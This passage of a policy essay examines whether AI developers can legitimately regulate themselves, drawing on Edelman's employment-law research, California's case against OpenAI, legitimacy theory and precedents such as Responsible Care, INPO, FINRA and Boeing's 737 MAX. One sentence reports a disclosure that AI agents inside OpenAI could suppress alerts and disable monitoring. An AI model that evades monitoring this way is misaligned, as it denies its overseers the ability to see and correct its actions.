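Research on employment law gives a reason to worry about where these laws might lead. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning unclear. In *Working Law* (2016), she described how employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, created complaint procedures and appointed staff to run them. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these measures as the way to comply. Judges gradually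 came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues found that this deference increased between 1965 and 1999 in a sample of about a thousand federal court opinions.

Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that a law regulates shape what the law means. This can harm the people the law is meant to protect. For example, an employer has a complaint procedure, but managers ignore the complaints. When an employee sues, the employer shows the court its written procedure, and the judge concludes that the employer took discrimination seriously.

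AI law already has some of the same features. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" are open to interpretation, and developers do much of the interpreting in their frameworks. When OpenAI answered the Midas Project, for example, it was explaining the meaning of a rule it had written itself. Connecticut has gone further by giving a successful assessment some weight in court before anybody knows how reliable such assessments are.

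Judges have not yet deferred to the paperwork, which is the last stage of Edelman's process. California's attorney general is using OpenAI's statements against it, and would have had less evidence if the company had published nothing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and contrasts them with its later disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

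This supports the reply that even a weak duty is useful because it creates records and a risk of liability. Johnston called SB 53's requirements very low, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. But since the law required OpenAI to follow its plan, his group could present a departure from it as a possible legal violation as well as a broken promise. OpenAI then had to defend its reading in public, and anyone can now compare that defence with its later actions.

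The evidence for this reply is weaker than it looks, though. Most of the records in the California case were not produced under SB 53. OpenAI volunteered some of them and gave others to the attorney general's office, which says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is also tiny for OpenAI. Gallagher compares it with the company's valuation at the time, $730 billion, of which it is about 0.00014 per cent.

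Liability can also make the records worse, because a company that can be penalised for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make vague ones. Anthropic's thin compliance document is consistent with that. Legislators could counter this by specifying what a framework must contain at a minimum, such as which risks a company must test for and what evidence it must keep.

Courts could guard against Edelman's problem by giving a company credit for a safeguard only after asking how well it worked. That may be harder with AI than in employment cases. An employee who sues for discrimination can at least testify about what happened at work, while the victim of an AI agent's break-in may have a good record of the attack but know nothing about the tests that came before it. If the developer produces a favourable assessment, the victim will need access to the evidence behind it to challenge it.

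## When is self-regulation legitimate?

An industry has a good claim to write its own safety rules if the people at risk have some say, outsiders can follow how the industry makes its decisions, and the rules work. AI developers' current arrangements give the people at risk little say and are unevenly transparent, and there is little evidence on whether they work. In other industries, self-regulation has generally worked better where somebody outside the industry could inspect and punish companies.

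### Being accepted and deserving it

"Legitimate" has two meanings. Sociologists often call an organisation legitimate when people believe its actions are proper by the standards of some community. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms of this belief. A bank may accept a developer's safety framework out of self-interest, because it wants to use the developer's model. A biologist may accept it on moral grounds, because she thinks the tests are right. Many users may take it for granted that developers set the rules.

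The other meaning of legitimacy is a justified right to make rules that affect other people, whatever those people believe. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) similarly distinguishes between seeming to meet the expectations of the people concerned and actually meeting them.

The two can differ because organisations can influence what people believe about them. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black explained that rule-makers can change to meet their critics' demands, try to change the demands, or satisfy only the groups whose support they need. They can also associate themselves with an organisation that people already trust. A developer that invites a respected evaluator to test its model may gain public confidence before the evaluator has found anything.

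Americans don't generally accept AI companies governing themselves. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety, even if this slows progress. They could be wrong about what would keep them safe.

### Three grounds for a right to make rules

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf identified two grounds on which the European Union might claim a right to govern. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions or being represented in them. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve the problem. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation with interested parties.

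Suppose a developer must decide how much help with biological weapons its model may give. Shareholders can influence the decision somewhat, and customers can go elsewhere. The people who might die in an epidemic can do neither, so the developer's claim to input legitimacy is weak. Its throughput legitimacy is stronger if it publishes the threshold and explains changes, but outsiders rarely hear the internal arguments. Output legitimacy is hard to judge because the absence of an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried.

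One ground for legitimacy can't simply replace another. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that good procedure is indispensable but no substitute for participation or results. A developer could publish the minutes of every safety meeting and still expose people to a danger they would have refused.

Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about a political system, and people don't generally expect a company to put the design of its app to a vote. The case for giving people a democratic say is much stronger when a company's decision could seriously harm those who never agreed to deal with it. Governments often fall short of these standards too, so a fair comparison is between self-regulation and the laws that a legislature is likely to pass and enforce.

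### Why rule-makers can't please everyone

A government agency can rely on its legal authority even if people dislike its decisions. A private rule-maker usually has to persuade people to follow its rules, and Black points out that the groups whose support it needs often make incompatible demands. Companies may respect a committee only if it consists of technical experts, while campaigners may respect it only if it includes the public. Some critics want careful procedures and others want quick decisions.

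To satisfy one group, a rule-maker may therefore have to give up something it values. The Financial Action Task Force wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards against money laundering, and in return it had to drop its blacklists of countries that broke them. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to different critics and, by one account that Black cites, ended up with little support from anyone. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, tries to limit conflict between groups by giving social, environmental and economic members separate voting chambers.

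An AI industry body would face similar choices. If the Frontier Model Forum admitted trade unions and consumer groups, it would represent more of the people affected, but its members might share less about weaknesses in their models. Black offers no general solution, but her analysis explains why an external audit will not satisfy everybody. An audit may reassure people who doubt a company's competence, but it does nothing for people who object that they had no say.

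### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Thomas, who wants binding regulation, accepts that much of this knowledge is secret or exists only in employees' heads, and that governments struggle to hire people who could interpret it. This is a strong reason to involve developers in designing tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results alone, since outsiders with good access have found weaknesses that a developer's own staff missed. As with technical standards, expertise also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

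Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up quickly and which can decide cases without following one country's law. When a new kind of attack appears, a developer can change its safeguards the same day. But a company can weaken its rules just as quickly. Wong notes that democratic policy-making is slow partly because lawmakers have to hear a range of views and answer to voters. The argument from speed works best for technical updates and emergency measures, and poorly for decisions to accept more risk.

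Some safety details would help attackers, so developers are right to keep them from the public. That doesn't justify keeping them from every outsider, since banking supervisors and nuclear inspectors already handle sensitive information without publishing it.

The best argument for self-regulation, at least for now, is that companies can learn what works before legislators fix it in law. A legislature that chose a test today could force every developer to repeat the same mistake, while several companies trying different methods might find a better test. But others can learn from these experiments only if the companies report their failures as well as their successes. Wong also warns that legislators may turn an industry's rules into law without reconsidering the commercial priorities behind them. A legislature could reduce that danger by letting developers choose their tests for a limited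 period, on condition that they report how well the tests predicted later problems.

### Three objections

A developer profits from releasing a model but may not pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects a release to earn $5 billion, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should expect to lose more than the company earns. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion and it still expects to profit. Many executives and engineers care about more than money, and they would also live with the consequences of a disaster. Their restraint may not last, though, if competitors take their customers. The audit trial in Gujarat also suggests that financial pressure can distort reporting even by people whose job is to measure accurately.

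The people affected also have no reliable say. Most companies make products without consulting the public, but in established industries, safety and liability laws set limits on the public's behalf. Where AI law leaves those limits to developers, nobody has set them for the public. Terms such as "responsible" and "fair" involve ethical choices, and Wong argues that if governments leave them undefined, companies will shape the debate about their meaning. A company could appoint members of the public to a safety committee, but it would still decide whom to appoint and whether to listen to them.

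Companies may adopt voluntary rules to forestall stricter laws. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, campaigning for a law is costly, so an industry can prevent a campaign by offering enough voluntary improvement that campaigning is no longer worthwhile. For example, if a strict law is worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it costs 4, the public would gain 6 from a campaign, and a voluntary scheme worth 7 would prevent one. The public would get less protection than under the law but would be better off overall, because it would avoid the cost of campaigning. They also found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the idea that the threat of regulation motivates companies.

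Forestalling a law is therefore not always harmful, but the public benefits only if the industry keeps its promises. If, while legislators are considering a law, a developer promises to pause dangerous work, then drops the promise once they have moved on, the public gets neither the law nor the pause. There is no good evidence that developers promised to pause in order to forestall laws, but several have since weakened those promises.

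### What Responsible Care achieved

Defenders of self-regulation often point to other industries. BBB National Programs says that advertising, product safety and other fields benefit from arrangements that fall between purely voluntary conduct and formal enforcement. Researchers have studied the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme particularly closely, because companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government.

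The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observed that such codes have appeared only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

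King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes how the programme required every member of the association to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

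To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used government data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the expected pollution from a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry. A facility that emitted more than expected had worse relative performance, even if it was small and emitted little in total.

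Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement became statistically insignificant when the researchers compared each company or facility with itself over time, although that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives little reason to think Responsible Care sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that the program slowed it.

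The industry as a whole still cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Later studies found different effects on pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among the studies that found voluntary programmes counter-productive. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership improved safety. The difference makes some sense, because an explosion destroys the company's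 own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

The industry eventually made the programme stricter. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a new security programme would include outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that the association made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. According to a government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outsiders with public data helped to fix a scheme that its members had been assessing for themselves.

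### Nuclear power, securities and the 737 MAX

Three other arrangements gave industry a large role but differed in who could check it.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO (nuclear power) | FINRA (securities) | Boeing's delegated certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked compliance? | Each company | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA's examiners | Boeing employees acting for the regulator |
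| What could follow a failure? | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from other operators, referral to the regulator | Fines, suspension, a permanent ban | The regulator could refuse certification |
| Was there a regulator behind the scheme? | None enforced the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Did companies share the cost of one company's failure? | Mainly through reputation | Through reputation and accident compensation | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokers | No formal arrangement |

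American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect plants, and INPO shares the results with the operators' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also stressed the presence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice told the commission what it had found, and in one case the commission shut the plant down. The commission's own rules may also explain some of the safety improvements.

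Nuclear operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's private insurance covers, American law requires every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect it by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding. When the whole industry bears the cost of failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

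INPO does less well on openness. It keeps its inspection reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold its copies from a campaign group. Confidentiality may encourage operators to admit mistakes, but it means the public has to rely on INPO and the commission.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokers, who must belong to it to do business. Thomas describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, approves FINRA's rules and can hear appeals against its decisions. Brokers can then appeal to a federal court.

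FINRA and its predecessor still missed serious misconduct. In 1994 two academics noticed from price data that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted certain shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the supervising body's board. Both FINRA and the SEC later failed for years to detect Bernie Madoff's fraud, which shows that a regulator backing a self-regulatory scheme can punish misconduct only if someone finds it.

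Boeing's case shows what happens when a regulator depends too heavily on a company for information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who still answered to Boeing managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did delegated certification work, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

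The FAA could refuse certification, and Boeing lost roughly $20 billion from the crashes and the grounding of the aircraft. Neither the threat of a sanction nor the company's own interest was enough, because the people with the information worked for Boeing and the FAA didn't fully understand MCAS when approving it. This fits King and Lenox's earlier suggestion that industry schemes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

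### Would a supervised industry body work for AI?

Thomas, a law student, proposes a version of FINRA for AI. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every large frontier developer to join an industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. The body would write binding rules, subject to public comment and the agency's approval. It could fine a developer, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, stop a company from operating. Fees from developers would pay for the body, so it could offer competitive salaries.

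In his example, a model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend the model and impose a fine. If the body does nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress had given it that power.

The proposal would supply the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. It would also address a legal obstacle, since competition law often prevents rival companies from agreeing to punish one another. Thomas argues that compulsory membership would let a developer invest in safety without losing business to a less careful rival. This protection would apply only among companies subject to American law. A foreign developer that lets anyone download its model's weights could ignore the body, and its model would remain available elsewhere.

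Informed outsiders would be harder to provide. The supervising agency would need its own experts and the right to inspect models and records directly. If it relied on the industry body's reports, and the body relied on staff on loan from developers, the agency could indirectly end up in the FAA's position. Thomas suggests taking expertise from the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center's experts are also in demand elsewhere.

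Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, who would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers but would each have much more influence. He wants every member to have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. With twelve members, the board would need at least thirteen independent directors to match FINRA's requirement for an independent majority, and Thomas does not say in his proposal that it would have them.

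He would also let minor changes, including updates to tests, take effect immediately, and the agency would have a period in which it could suspend them. But a small change to a test can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. Congress could let changes take effect immediately only if they make a requirement stricter, and require the body to get approval before relaxing one.

The proposal creates nothing like the nuclear operators' shared liability. Developers already have some reason to worry about one another's failures, because a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them. But a developer can gain customers when a rival gets into trouble. A compulsory compensation fund would give each member a financial reason to report a careless competitor. The fund could not cover the worst catastrophes, and it might give members a reason to hide incidents that would trigger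 payments, so the agency would still need to inspect members.

Public comment, independent directors and a right of appeal would give outsiders more influence than they have over company frameworks now. Congress would also have chosen the arrangement, whereas it did not choose the frameworks. Whether the rules would prevent serious harm is uncertain. The comparison with FINRA cannot resolve this, because a broker's customer can often get money back after a fraud, while some of the harms AI developers warn about would be irreversible.
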